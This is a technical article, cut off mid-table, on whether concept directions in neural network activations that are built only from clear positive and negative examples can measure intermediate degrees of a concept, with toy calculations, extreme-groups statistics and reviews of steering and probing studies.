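# Concept directions built only from clear positive and negative examples

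## How a concept direction is built and what it means for it to track degree

A neural network processes a text or an image in stages called layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the input's activation at that layer. An activation is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number, often several thousand in total. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts that people recognise, such as sentiment or truthfulness, correspond to directions in that space.

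A concept direction is a vector intended to point from the absence of a concept, or from its opposite, towards its presence. To find one, researchers usually collect inputs that clearly show the concept and inputs that clearly lack or oppose it, record the model's activations on both groups, and compute a direction that leads from the second group to the first. They can then take the dot product of a new input's activation with the direction to get a projection score, which they read as the amount of the concept in that input. They can also steer the model by multiplying the direction by a steering coefficient and adding the result to the activations while the model generates text, which pushes the output towards the concept.

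Often the examples are all clear extremes, inputs that nearly everyone would label the same way, and the result is an extreme-only direction. But people also want to know whether a reply was slightly rude or a request somewhat dangerous. It is unclear whether a direction computed without any such intermediate cases can measure them.

### Four requests and one direction

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a network assigns these illustrative activations to two clearly polite requests and two clearly rude ones.

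| Request | Activation | Projection score |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you be so kind as to send the file? Thank you!" | (5, 2) | 24 |
| "I am sorry to trouble you, but might I have the file?" | (3, 4) | 20 |
| "Give me the file, idiot." | (1, 0) | 4 |
| "Your incompetence is remarkable. Send the file." | (−1, 2) | 0 |

The polite activations average (4, 3) and the rude ones (0, 1). Subtracting gives (4, 2), the mean-difference direction. In general, for a set *P* of positive examples and a set *N* of negative ones, with *a*(*x*) for the activation of input *x*:

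$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a(x)$$

The projection score of an input is *v* · *a*(*x*), which is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. For the first request this is 4 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 24. Any threshold between 4 and 20 sorts the four requests correctly, and the natural choice is 12, halfway between the average scores of the two groups. A request scores above 12 exactly when its activation is nearer to the polite average than to the rude one, which is why statisticians also call the mean difference the centroid method, a name recorded in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013).

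Each layer of a language model produces one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word), so researchers must also choose which tokens' vectors to use. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) uses the vector at the last token of the prompt. Other researchers average the vectors over many tokens.

Many researchers use contrast pairs, in which one input shows the concept and the other, matched in other respects, shows its absence or opposite. Averaging the differences within the pairs gives the same vector as the formula above. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding this vector to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. The theorem does not cover inputs that show the concept to an intermediate degree.

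### Other estimators, and where the method stands

Three other estimators are common. Principal component analysis (PCA) of pair differences subtracts the average difference from each pair's difference and takes the direction along which the remainders vary most. The sign of this direction is arbitrary, so researchers fix it with labelled examples, as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) explains. Logistic regression finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable, and those weights are the direction. A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the flat boundary that separates the groups with the widest margin, and the direction is perpendicular to that boundary.

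These criteria weight the examples differently, so they can produce different directions. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) works through one such case, in which the two groups differ in both spread and size. PCA can even fail to find a direction. In the four-request example, pairing the first request with the third and the second with the fourth gives a difference of (4, 2) both times. Because the differences don't vary, there is no principal component, but the mean difference is still exactly (4, 2). Im and Li make this point with a similar toy case. When they steered a Llama chat model on seven behaviours, the mean difference gave the highest accuracy on every one. For refusal, it reached 90%, compared with 80% for a classifier direction and 64% for PCA of differences.

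*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes an early form of the method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), developed mainly for image classifiers. An analyst gathers, for example, photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, trains a linear classifier to separate the model's activations on the two sets, and takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The negative examples here merely lack the concept. In a variant, they show a second named concept, and the projection shows which of the two concepts an image is closer to.

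Current work applies the same idea to language models on a much larger scale, mostly with mean differences. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write about two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of a concept and its antagonist, such as honesty and deception, with 1,000 stories at each pole. Each story shares its set-up with one written for the opposite pole. The researchers averaged each story's activations over its tokens, leaving out the first 50, and subtracted one pole's mean from the other's. They used these directions to detect concepts in real conversations and to steer answers. They assign a direction to each pair rather than to a single concept, because the same concept set against a different opposite can yield a different vector.

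### Concepts with a middle

Politeness, danger and sadness come in degrees, and we describe them with gradable words. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes such a word as having an open threshold: "tall" means taller than some height *t*, but the word's meaning does not fix *t*. A man of 180 cm is therefore a borderline case. Measuring him again would not settle whether he is tall, because his height is already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls borderline cases "inquiry resistant". Many concepts are also vague because several qualities count towards them and no rule fixes their weights. For example, it can be unclear how polite a request is if it thanks the reader warmly but is presumptuous.

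In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) had five people rate the politeness of each of some 11,000 online requests on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite". They averaged the five ratings after adjusting for how each rater used the scale. Among requests from Wikipedia editors, all five raters fell on the same side of the scale for 62% of the least polite quarter and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two quarters between. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since five scores that average close to neutral will seldom all lie on one side of it, but the low agreement still shows how much of an ordinary sample is borderline.

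*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), a shared competition in emotion detection, had annotators rate each emotion, including sadness, from 0 (none) to 3 (high intensity). The organisers counted an emotion as present if at least two annotators gave it 1 or more and the average exceeded 0.5. A text rated 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 for sadness therefore gets the same label as a text rated 3 by all five annotators. Danger also comes in degrees, and a question about which household cleaners are unsafe to mix falls somewhere between a question about the weather and a request for help with a poison. Harmful language, a related case, has explicit scales. One of the collections analysed in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) uses a five-step scale from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic".

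### An uncertain label is a different thing from an intermediate degree

Suppose that six people rate how offensive a comment is, from 0 to 2. If all six answer 1, they agree on a middle degree. If three answer 0 and three answer 2, the average is also 1, but nobody thinks the comment is mildly offensive. Zhang and Çöltekin report exactly this split for an April Fools' Day joke about Donald Trump and fake news. To separate the two situations they define an opposition index,

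$$2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

where the three terms are the shares of raters at the low end, the high end and the middle of the scale. The split comment scores 1, the maximum, and the unanimous one scores 0. Even a split has more than one possible cause. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates real differences of interpretation between annotators from plain measurement error, the inconsistency with which each annotator expresses a view.

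A single judge's uncertainty, whether the judge is human or machine, is also different from degree. If a sealed envelope is equally likely to hold an effusive letter of thanks or an insult, the probability that the letter is polite is one half, but the letter is not half polite. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, make the same distinction: a probability is a degree of belief in a statement that is either true or false, while a degree of truth belongs to a vague statement that may be more or less true. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* adds a formal difference. The probabilities of two events do not in general determine the probability of both together, whereas degrees of truth, at least in standard fuzzy logic, combine by a fixed rule.

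Researchers sometimes use a classifier trained only on clear examples to measure degree. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained a classifier on the most and least polite quarters of their data, then used its class probabilities as politeness scores for about 400,000 requests. A score of 0.5 could come from a mildly polite request, one with conflicting cues, or one with no cues the classifier could use. Papers also interpret projection scores differently. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, a larger projection means more of the concept. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026), an intermediate score on an axis between two classes means weaker alignment with either class. Under the second interpretation, a weather report could score in the middle of the politeness axis without being moderately polite.

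### Four senses of tracking degree

Whether a direction "tracks degree" depends on what one asks of the score.

At minimum, a scale must give the higher score to whichever of two inputs has more of the concept. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal.

Correct spacing further requires that equal steps in degree produce equal steps in score, which makes the scale an interval scale. A test of spacing is only as reliable as the ratings it uses. Zhang and Çöltekin, for example, assume that the steps of their rating scales are equally far apart.

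A meaningful zero is a fixed score at which the concept is absent, and a meaningful threshold is one at which it begins to apply. OnlineStatBook's *Levels of Measurement* notes that it makes sense to call one value twice another only if the scale has a true zero. On a scale between two opposites, the point of interest may instead be neutrality. A projection score of 0 is not necessarily that point. Scherbakov and colleagues take positive values as pointing to the concept and negative values as pointing to its antagonist, but they re-centre and rescale the scores before comparing several concepts, because the distributions may have different centres and scales.

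The remaining sense is specificity, which means that the score rises with this concept and not with something that accompanies it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the CEO photographs contained suits and ties. Choosing examples carefully reduces this problem. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs an automated agent to use 25 contrast pairs with varied sentence structure, so that the direction does not reflect one kind of syntax.

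If a score spaces examples correctly, it also orders them correctly. Apart from this, a score can track degree in one sense without tracking it in another. For example, a threshold can be in the right place while the order on either side of it is wrong. A score can also order a whole test set correctly by politeness while actually tracking formality, if formality happens to rise with politeness in that set.

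### Perfect separation with a disordered middle

We can now add four more requests to the example and score them with the same direction, (4, 2). Suppose raters used a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, and rated both clearly polite requests 95 and both clearly rude ones 5.

| Request | Rating | Activation | Projection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send the file when you're done." | 30 | (3, 1) | 14 |
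| "Can you send the file?" | 50 | (2, 1) | 10 |
| "Could you send the file, please?" | 70 | (4, 1) | 18 |
| "The undersigned requires the file by noon." | 50 | (2, 6) | 20 |

The order is wrong, because "Send the file when you're done" scores above "Can you send the file?" although raters found it less polite. The spacing is also wrong. From "Can you" to "Could you, please", the rating rises by 20 points and the score by 8. From there to the clearly polite requests, the rating rises by another 25 points, but the score rises by only 4 on average. The threshold of 12 sorted the extremes without error, but it puts a request that raters found rather rude on the polite side.

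Specificity fails in the last row. Suppose the second number in each activation tracks formality. The polite examples were somewhat more formal than the rude ones, averaging 3 against 1, so the subtraction gave formality a weight of 2. "The undersigned requires the file by noon" therefore scores 20, the same as a request that opens with an apology. Without that weight it would score 8, the same as "Can you send the file?", and the raters did rate those two requests the same.

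The original four requests are still perfectly separated. We could instead choose middle activations whose scores followed the ratings exactly, and those four requests would look the same.

Measurements by Scherbakov and colleagues show a related gap in real models. Directions built from only 8 stories per pole separated unseen stories well, with a median AUROC (the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. Yet two directions computed from independent sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, an angle of more than 60 degrees. Two directions that far apart can both separate the extremes well and still rank intermediate texts quite differently. More data removes this instability. Directions from two separate halves of the full 1,000 stories had a cosine similarity of 0.994 to 0.995. However,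 every story was written for one pole or the other, so this comparison does not test how the directions score intermediate texts.

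## Why extraction methods keep clear examples and drop the middle

Scherbakov and colleagues had no intermediate stories to discard. Other researchers exclude intermediate examples at a different stage, some by writing prompts that permit only two answers. Others start with a wide range of examples and discard those a judge rates as intermediate, sometimes from the test data as well as the training data. If intermediate examples remain in the test data, researchers can at least use them to check a direction built only from clear examples.

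### Opposed instructions

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes two extraction procedures, and only the one for what it calls functions leaves out intermediate cases. Functions are things a model does, such as lying or seeking power. The researchers give a chat model the same text under two opposed instructions, with no intermediate instruction such as pretending to be a fairly honest person. For honesty, the model must pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. For power-seeking, it plays either "an ambitious, power-seeking" person or "a docile, power-aversive" one.

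They then cut each response off after every token in turn, record the activation at the last remaining token, and subtract the activation under one instruction from the matching activation under the other. Before applying PCA, they reverse the sign of every other difference. In the four-request example, this would turn the two identical differences into (4, 2) and (−4, −2), and PCA would find the line through them.

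For concepts such as truthfulness or risk, the researchers instead use a template that prompts the model to consider how much of the concept a text contains. The texts need no labels. The researchers pair them at random and apply PCA to the differences, so borderline texts stay in. They report that random pairs often work well, but that results are typically more consistent when the concept varies more within each pair, which is a reason to choose extreme examples.

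For risk, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote moderately risky actions as well as very risky and not risky ones. A direction extracted from 50 pairs gave the riskier action in each new pair the higher projection score 90.7% of the time. This tests only the order within each pair, and one overall accuracy does not show how well the direction ranked the moderately risky actions.

### Questions with two answers

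*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a simpler method, which subtracts one prompt's activation from another's. If one prompt expresses love, the other can express "hate or indifference". These are quite different choices, since indifference lies somewhere between hate and love.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair with hundreds, each built from a two-option multiple-choice question. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and asks whether it consents, with A for yes and B for no. The researchers append the letter for the behaviour to one copy of the question and the letter for its opposite to the other, record the activation at each letter, and average the differences over all pairs. Neither option lets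 the model accept only a little slang, or accept it only with some users.

Using many pairs reduces noise in the direction but doesn't add intermediate answers. The main test also lacks them, because it consists of 50 held-out questions per behaviour in the same two-option format. Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed, but used these ratings to assess the effect of steering, not to compute the direction.

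Researchers still use this construction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) computes its directions by subtracting the activation at a "source endpoint" from the activation at a "target endpoint" and averaging the differences.

### Filtering by a judge

A model may not play the role it is given, so some researchers check the responses before using them. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used opposing system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) to elicit or suppress a character trait, then filtered the responses by a language model's score for the trait.

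Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used similar methods in *The Assistant Axis* to study how far a model departs from its default character as a helpful assistant. They listed 275 roles, such as jester, consultant and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. They paired every prompt with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A smaller language model then sorted the responses into three groups. In "fully role-playing" responses, the model being studied took on the role and did not mention being an AI. In "somewhat role-playing" responses, it still identified as an AI but showed some attributes of the role. The researchers discarded the remaining responses, which showed no role-playing.

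They kept a role if at least ten of its responses fell into one of the first two groups, and averaged the groups separately. A single role could therefore yield a "fully robot" vector and a "somewhat robot" vector. But to compute the Assistant Axis, they subtracted the mean of only the "fully" vectors from the default assistant's average activation, leaving out the "somewhat" responses they had already collected and labelled.

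A comparison in the same paper gives a rough idea of how much leaving out the intermediate responses could matter. Lu and colleagues also ran PCA on all the role vectors, including the "somewhat" ones. At the middle layer, the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 (an angle of less than 45 degrees) with the Assistant Axis in all three models they studied. They found the two directions equally effective for their interventions. But the comparison changes the estimator as well as the data, so it can't isolate the effect of the intermediate responses. A more direct check would be whether the "somewhat" vectors project between the default assistant and the "fully" vectors.

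### Probes for high-stakes requests

The most explicit filter is in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a safety monitoring study by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025). They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to flag conversations that might lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and gave each one two scores from 1 to 10, one for the stakes and one for GPT-4o's confidence. The researchers removed every example with a stakes score from 4 to 7 or a confidence score below 8.

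Before examples reach the probe, one rule removes those of intermediate degree, even clear ones, such as an example with stakes of 5 and confidence of 10. The other removes those with uncertain labels, such as an example with stakes of 9 and confidence of 6.

The researchers applied the same filter to their evaluation data, drawn from six existing collections, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. Ambiguous items are therefore missing from both training and testing. The researchers then balanced the remaining items evenly between high-stakes and low-stakes. On these test sets, the probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones.

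McKenzie and colleagues propose using such a probe as a first stage that takes little compute. It scores every conversation, and those nearest the median score go to a larger language model that takes more compute. In real use, many of the conversations near the median could be of medium stakes, but none were in the evaluation. The experiment therefore shows how well the two stages handle clear cases that are difficult for the probe. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that performance falls on conceptually ambiguous datasets, where human annotators also agree less. This happened even after the filter had removed the most ambiguous items.

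### What researchers gain

Clear examples have fewer label errors. If a fraction *e* of the examples in each of two equally large groups belongs to the other, and the errors are random, the difference between the group means shrinks to 1 − 2*e* times the length it would have with correct labels. With one label in five wrong, it shrinks to 60%. On average it still points the same way, but the noise is larger relative to the signal.

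In *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) simulated two measurements of the same quantity for 1,000 cases. When the measurements had a correlation of 0.90, none of the 500 cases in the top and bottom quarters on the first measurement moved to the opposite quarter on the second. With a correlation of 0.80, one did. But even at 0.90, 118 of the 500 fell into the middle half on the second measurement. Selecting examples by a single score from a judge will therefore put some fairly ordinary ones in the extreme groups.

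Extremes also give a larger signal for the same number of examples. 100 cases from the outer quarters give as much statistical power (the chance of detecting a relationship that exists) as about 186 drawn at random, according to the formula that Preacher and colleagues use. With a fixed pool, going too far out lowers power because few cases remain. In 1961 the statistician Leonard Feldt calculated that comparing group averages is most powerful with about 27% of the pool in each group, if the correlation is small and the data are normally distributed. Fowler (1992), in *Using the extreme groups strategy when measures are not normally distributed*, found by simulation that the best share was about the same for other distributions, except for an extremely flat one.

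The main practical advantage of opposed prompts may be that they need no ratings. A researcher who tells a model to be honest and then dishonest has the labels before the model writes anything. The politeness ratings in the previous section, by comparison, took roughly 55,000 individual judgements.

A fourth, weaker argument for dropping the middle is that measurements there are unreliable. Preacher and colleagues computed the reliability of a hypothetical 15-item personality scale, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Reliability was 0.42 in the middle half of the population and 0.35 in each outer quarter. Combining the two outer quarters raised it to 0.88, above the 0.81 for the whole population, but only because combining two distant groups adds real variation, without making any individual score more accurate.

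A request's rating can still be useful when people disagree about which side of neutral it falls on. Suppose five people rate a request 48, 49, 51, 52 and 53 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The request is a poor example for a two-way classifier because they disagree about the side, but it is a good example for a graded scale because their ratings are all within five points of each other.

### The price of extreme groups

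Psychologists call this way of sampling the extreme-groups design. Alfred Binet used it in 1900 to compare the results of a series of mental tests between the five children judged most intelligent and the six judged least intelligent in a class of 32. Its main drawback is that it exaggerates how strongly two quantities are correlated.

Suppose that degree and projection score follow a bivariate normal distribution, so that each has a bell-shaped distribution and the relationship between them is a straight line with even scatter. Let their correlation across all examples be *r*. A researcher now keeps only a share *p* of the examples at each end of the degree scale. The variance of degree among the examples that remain is *k* times what it was, and the correlation becomes *r*′:

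$$k = 1 + \frac{z\,h}{p}, \qquad r' = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 k}}$$

Here *z* is the cut-off in standard deviations from the mean, and *h* is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The examples are further apart along the line while the scatter around it stays the same, so the scatter is smaller relative to their spread.

If the true correlation is 0.30 and we keep only the top and bottom quarters, *z* is 0.674 and *h* is 0.318, so *k* = 1 + 0.674 × 0.318 / 0.25 = 1.86. The new correlation is 0.30 × 1.363 / √(0.91 + 0.09 × 1.86) = 0.39. The table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column gives the approximate AUROC, because papers on concept directions report AUROC more often than correlation.

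| Examples kept | Variance of degree (*k*) | Correlation | AUROC, high group against low |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, split at the midpoint | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Top and bottom third | 1.47 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Top and bottom quarter | 1.86 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Top and bottom 10% | 3.25 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Top and bottom 2% | 5.97 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The direction and the projection scores are the same in every row. At a correlation of 0.30, degree accounts for 9% of the variance in the scores. When only the top and bottom 2% are kept, as in one study of face images, degree appears to account for 37%.

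The distortion is greatest when the true correlation is near 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1 (Preacher, 2015). Keeping only the top and bottom quarters of the examples raises a correlation of 0.50 to 0.62, but raises one of 0.95 only to 0.97. A high AUROC on extreme examples could therefore come from a direction that follows degree closely, or from a mediocre direction given an easy test.

Selecting only the extremes doesn't change the slope, the average change in projection score per unit of degree, if the relationship is a straight line. A researcher who knows how much degree varies in the full population can also correct the inflated correlation. With *k* = 5.97, the formula brings 0.61 back to 0.30. Preacher and colleagues had not seen any recent study that used extreme groups make this correction. Both the slope and the correction depend on the relationship being a straight line, which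 researchers can't check without examples from the middle.

### Why a held-out test does not help

Researchers normally guard against overoptimistic results by testing on examples not used in training. This catches a direction that fits accidents of its training set, but it doesn't correct the inflation in the table, which comes from how the test examples were chosen. If researchers filter the test set the same way as the training set, a direction with a correlation of 0.30 will also score 0.61 on held-out extremes, however many there are.

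The high-stakes probes' AUROC of 0.91 is therefore an estimate for traffic with no medium-stakes conversations. How far it would fall on ordinary traffic depends on how common those conversations are and how the probes score them, and the filtered test sets contain no information about either.

The usual argument that dropping the middle saves on measurement is also weak in this case. Preacher and colleagues accept selecting extremes for this reason in pilot studies, but they advise against discarding the middle after measuring everyone because doing so generally loses statistical power. GPT-4o had already given every candidate example a stakes score before the researchers removed those scored 4 to 7. Keeping the confidently scored examples among them for a separate graded test would have required no new labels.

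## What the difference between two extremes can and cannot determine

A mean-difference direction built from clear extremes depends only on the averages of the two groups. It can still rank intermediate inputs correctly only if the average activation moves further along that direction as the degree of the concept rises.

### The order condition

Let *t* be the degree, from 0 at the negative extreme to 1 at the positive extreme, and let *h*(*t*) be the average activation of inputs of degree *t*. As *t* rises, *h*(*t*) traces a path through activation space. The mean-difference direction joins the two ends of the path, *v* = *h*(1) − *h*(0), and the average projection score at degree *t* is *s*(*t*) = *v* · *h*(*t*). The slope of the path, *h*′(*t*), is the vector by which the average activation changes per unit of degree, so the score changes at the rate

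$$s'(t) = v \cdot h'(t)$$

The average scores keep the right order exactly when this dot product is positive along the whole path, except possibly at isolated points where it is zero. The path must therefore run at less than a right angle to *v* everywhere else. Where the angle is larger than that, the score falls as the degree rises.

The two end means determine only the average of this dot product:

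$$\int_0^1 v \cdot h'(t)\,dt = v \cdot \big(h(1) - h(0)\big) = |v|^2$$

The average score at the positive extreme exceeds the average at the negative extreme by the squared length of *v*, which is positive whenever the two means differ. But the score can still fall along part of the path from the negative extreme to the positive one. More examples at each extreme would locate the ends of this path more precisely but add no information about its middle.

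Correct spacing requires more. The dot product must equal |*v*|² at every degree. It is easiest to check this on a rescaled score, which is 0 at the negative extreme and 1 at the positive one:

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{v \cdot \big(h(t) - h(0)\big)}{|v|^2}$$

If the spacing is correct, an input of degree 0.25 scores 0.25 on average.

The condition concerns averages. Inputs with the same degree of the concept have different activations, so two texts can be ranked in the wrong order even if the averages are in the right order. The same condition applies to a direction *w* from logistic regression or a support vector machine, with *w* in place of *v*. Those methods also use the spread of examples within each group, but if both groups are extreme, neither contains intermediate examples. For a concept with separate levels, such as a five-point rating, the slope becomes the change from one level's average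 to the next.

### A straight path

In the earlier politeness example, the rude requests averaged (0, 1) and the polite ones (4, 3), so *v* = (4, 2) and |*v*|² = 20. If intermediate requests lie on the line between these averages, evenly spaced by degree of politeness from 0 (rude) to 1 (polite), then a request of degree 0.25 has an average activation of (1, 1.5) and a score of 7. Rude requests average 2 and polite ones 22, so the rescaled score is (7 − 2) / 20 = 0.25, and the scores give both the correct order and the correct spacing. Reading a projection score as the amount of a concept assumes that intermediate examples lie roughly on this line and are spaced roughly evenly by degree.

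Even when the average activation moves in a straight line as the degree increases, it can move at an uneven rate. If it has covered only *t*² of the distance at degree *t*, a request of degree 0.5 scores 0.25, although the scores still put requests in the correct order.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained very small networks only on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden ranking, then examined the vector learned for each item. With 15 items, the vectors lay close to a line in rank order, and rank had a correlation of 0.96 with position along it. Neighbouring items were further apart near the ends of the line than in the middle. Singh's explanation is that training penalises long vectors, and that comparisons with two neighbours hold a middle item towards the centre, while an end item is compared with only one neighbour and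 can drift outwards. A direction from the first item to the last would therefore rank the items well but understate the differences in the middle.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model trained on ordinary text, the results were less tidy. Singh recorded activations for the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months and a set of adjectives running from "tiny" to "gigantic", and looked for principal components along which the items fell in order. The adjectives were roughly in order, with the words for small sizes at one end and "enormous" and "gigantic" at the other. The digits' positions on the second component had a correlation of about 0.81 with their rank. For the months the correlation was 0.41, which twelve items in random order could easily produce. Singh attributes this weak result to the calendar being a cycle, which doesn't fit on a line. These results show that a direction can put items in roughly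 the right order, at least for digits and sizes. Singh did not test whether subtracting the smallest item from the largest would find such a direction.

### A curved path

Now let the path be a half circle of radius 1, from (−1, 0) over the top to (1, 0), with degree increasing evenly along it. Then *h*(*t*) = (−cos π*t*, sin π*t*), *v* = (2, 0), and the rescaled score is (1 − cos π*t*) / 2. The scores are in the correct order but unevenly spaced. For example, degree 0.25 scores 0.15 and degree 0.1 scores only 0.02. The scores understate differences in degree near each extreme and overstate them in the middle. The midpoint of the path is (0, 1), one radius away from the straight line between the extremes.

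For an arc of any angle θ below a full circle, the rescaled score is

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sin\big(\theta\,(t - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)}{2\sin(\theta/2)}$$

| Path | Score at degree 1/6 | Score at degree 1/4 | Score at degree 1/2 | Distance of midpoint from the line, as a share of the length of *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90-degree arc | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
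| 180-degree arc | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 270-degree arc | −0.21 | −0.15 | 0.50 | 1.21 |

A gentle bend in the path distorts the scores only a little. On the 270-degree arc, however, the path first moves away from the positive extreme, and scores fall as the degree rises in the first sixth and the last sixth. An input of degree 1/6 scores below one that lacks the concept, and an input of degree 1/3 scores the same as one that lacks it. An input of degree 5/6 scores 1.21, which is higher than the positive extreme.

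All four paths can have the same two end means, and therefore the same *v* and the same gap between the extremes. They also give the same score at the midpoint, so a researcher who tested the direction only on moderate examples and found that they scored halfway could not rule out any of the four. Examples at a quarter and three quarters of the scale would be more informative.

Language models represent some quantities on curves. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months in circles. They call a representation irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer calendar arithmetic questions.

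If the twelve months were evenly spaced around a circle, the first and last would be neighbours. Subtracting January from December would give a short vector, and the months with the most extreme scores along it would be March and April at one end and September and October at the other. Politeness doesn't wrap around like this, so a circle is a poor model for it, but quantities with a definite beginning and end can also lie on a curve.

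In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) studied how a small version of GPT-2 represents the years of the twentieth century. The years lay on a curve that bent through several dimensions. They were in almost perfect order along it (rank correlation above 0.99), but later years were spaced further apart than earlier ones. Distances along the curve matched a logarithmic scale counted back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, 1950 is 31% of the way from 1900 to 1999. These figures describe positions along the curve, and even if the years were in perfect order there, projecting them onto a single direction could put them out of order.

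Modell and colleagues also explain how a model can represent a quantity along a curve while a single direction still recovers it. Suppose that a quantity *z* from 0 to 1 has the activation (√(1 − *z*²), *z*), which traces a quarter circle. The direction (0, 1) recovers *z* exactly. The difference between the extremes is a different direction, (−1, 1). When scores along it are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, *z* = 0.5 gets a score of 0.32. So subtracting the extremes may not find a direction that preserves the spacing of the values, even if one exists.

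The most detailed case comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides when to break a line in text of fixed width. To do this, the model must keep track of the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe fitted to activations over the full range of counts predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variation. But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lay on a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Replacing the activation for one count with the average for another changed whether the model predicted a line break, so the model does use this representation.

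As two counts move apart, the cosine similarity of their average activations falls, becomes negative and then turns positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing". It implies that scores on a direction built only from the extremes may fall as the count increases, although they did not compute such a direction. If all the averages have about the same length, the score of a count on *v* is proportional to its similarity to count 150 minus its similarity to count 1. As the count increases, its similarity to count 1 eventually starts to rise again, and the score then falls unless its similarity to count 150 rises at least as fast. The linear probe avoids this problem because it was fitted to every count.

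The same researchers explain why a curve is useful to the model. Placing 150 distinguishable values on a straight line requires either very long vectors or very small gaps. A curve through a few extra dimensions keeps neighbouring values distinct without long vectors. Near the end of the network, the model represents the length of the next word and the number of characters left on the line. The researchers examined these quantities only for values from 1 to 15 and found moderate curvature. If a model distinguishes only a few degrees of politeness, its path for politeness might be nearly straight, but this is a conjecture. Counts, years and days have exact values, so a concept that people judge by impression may be represented differently.

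There may also be no continuous path between the extremes. Engels and colleagues had found signs that the circle of weekdays in Mistral 7B represents time continuously, with early hours shifting a day's activation towards the day before and late hours towards the day after. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in three models by combining 22 clock times with each of the seven days. Its main results are for Llama-3.1-8B. Time of day shifted activations along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. A phrase such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much as time of day did, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. The gaps between days also stayed unfilled when it was uncertain which of two days was meant, and in natural text.

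Weekdays are separate categories, so this result may not carry over to politeness or danger. But it shows that a smooth curve through a few observed averages can pass through regions the model doesn't use, which also matters for steering. Researchers need real examples at the intermediate degrees to check the order condition.

### A feature that comes only with the extremes

Writers who want to show a concept clearly often add other features as well as increasing its degree. An example of high praise may also contain exclamation marks and words such as "absolutely". Suppose the first number in an activation measures the strength of the praise and the second measures emphatic wording. If texts without praise average (0, 0) and the extreme examples of praise average (1, 2), the difference between them is *v* = (1, 2).

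| Text | Activation | Projection score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No praise, plain wording | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Strong praise, plain wording | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | 0.15 |
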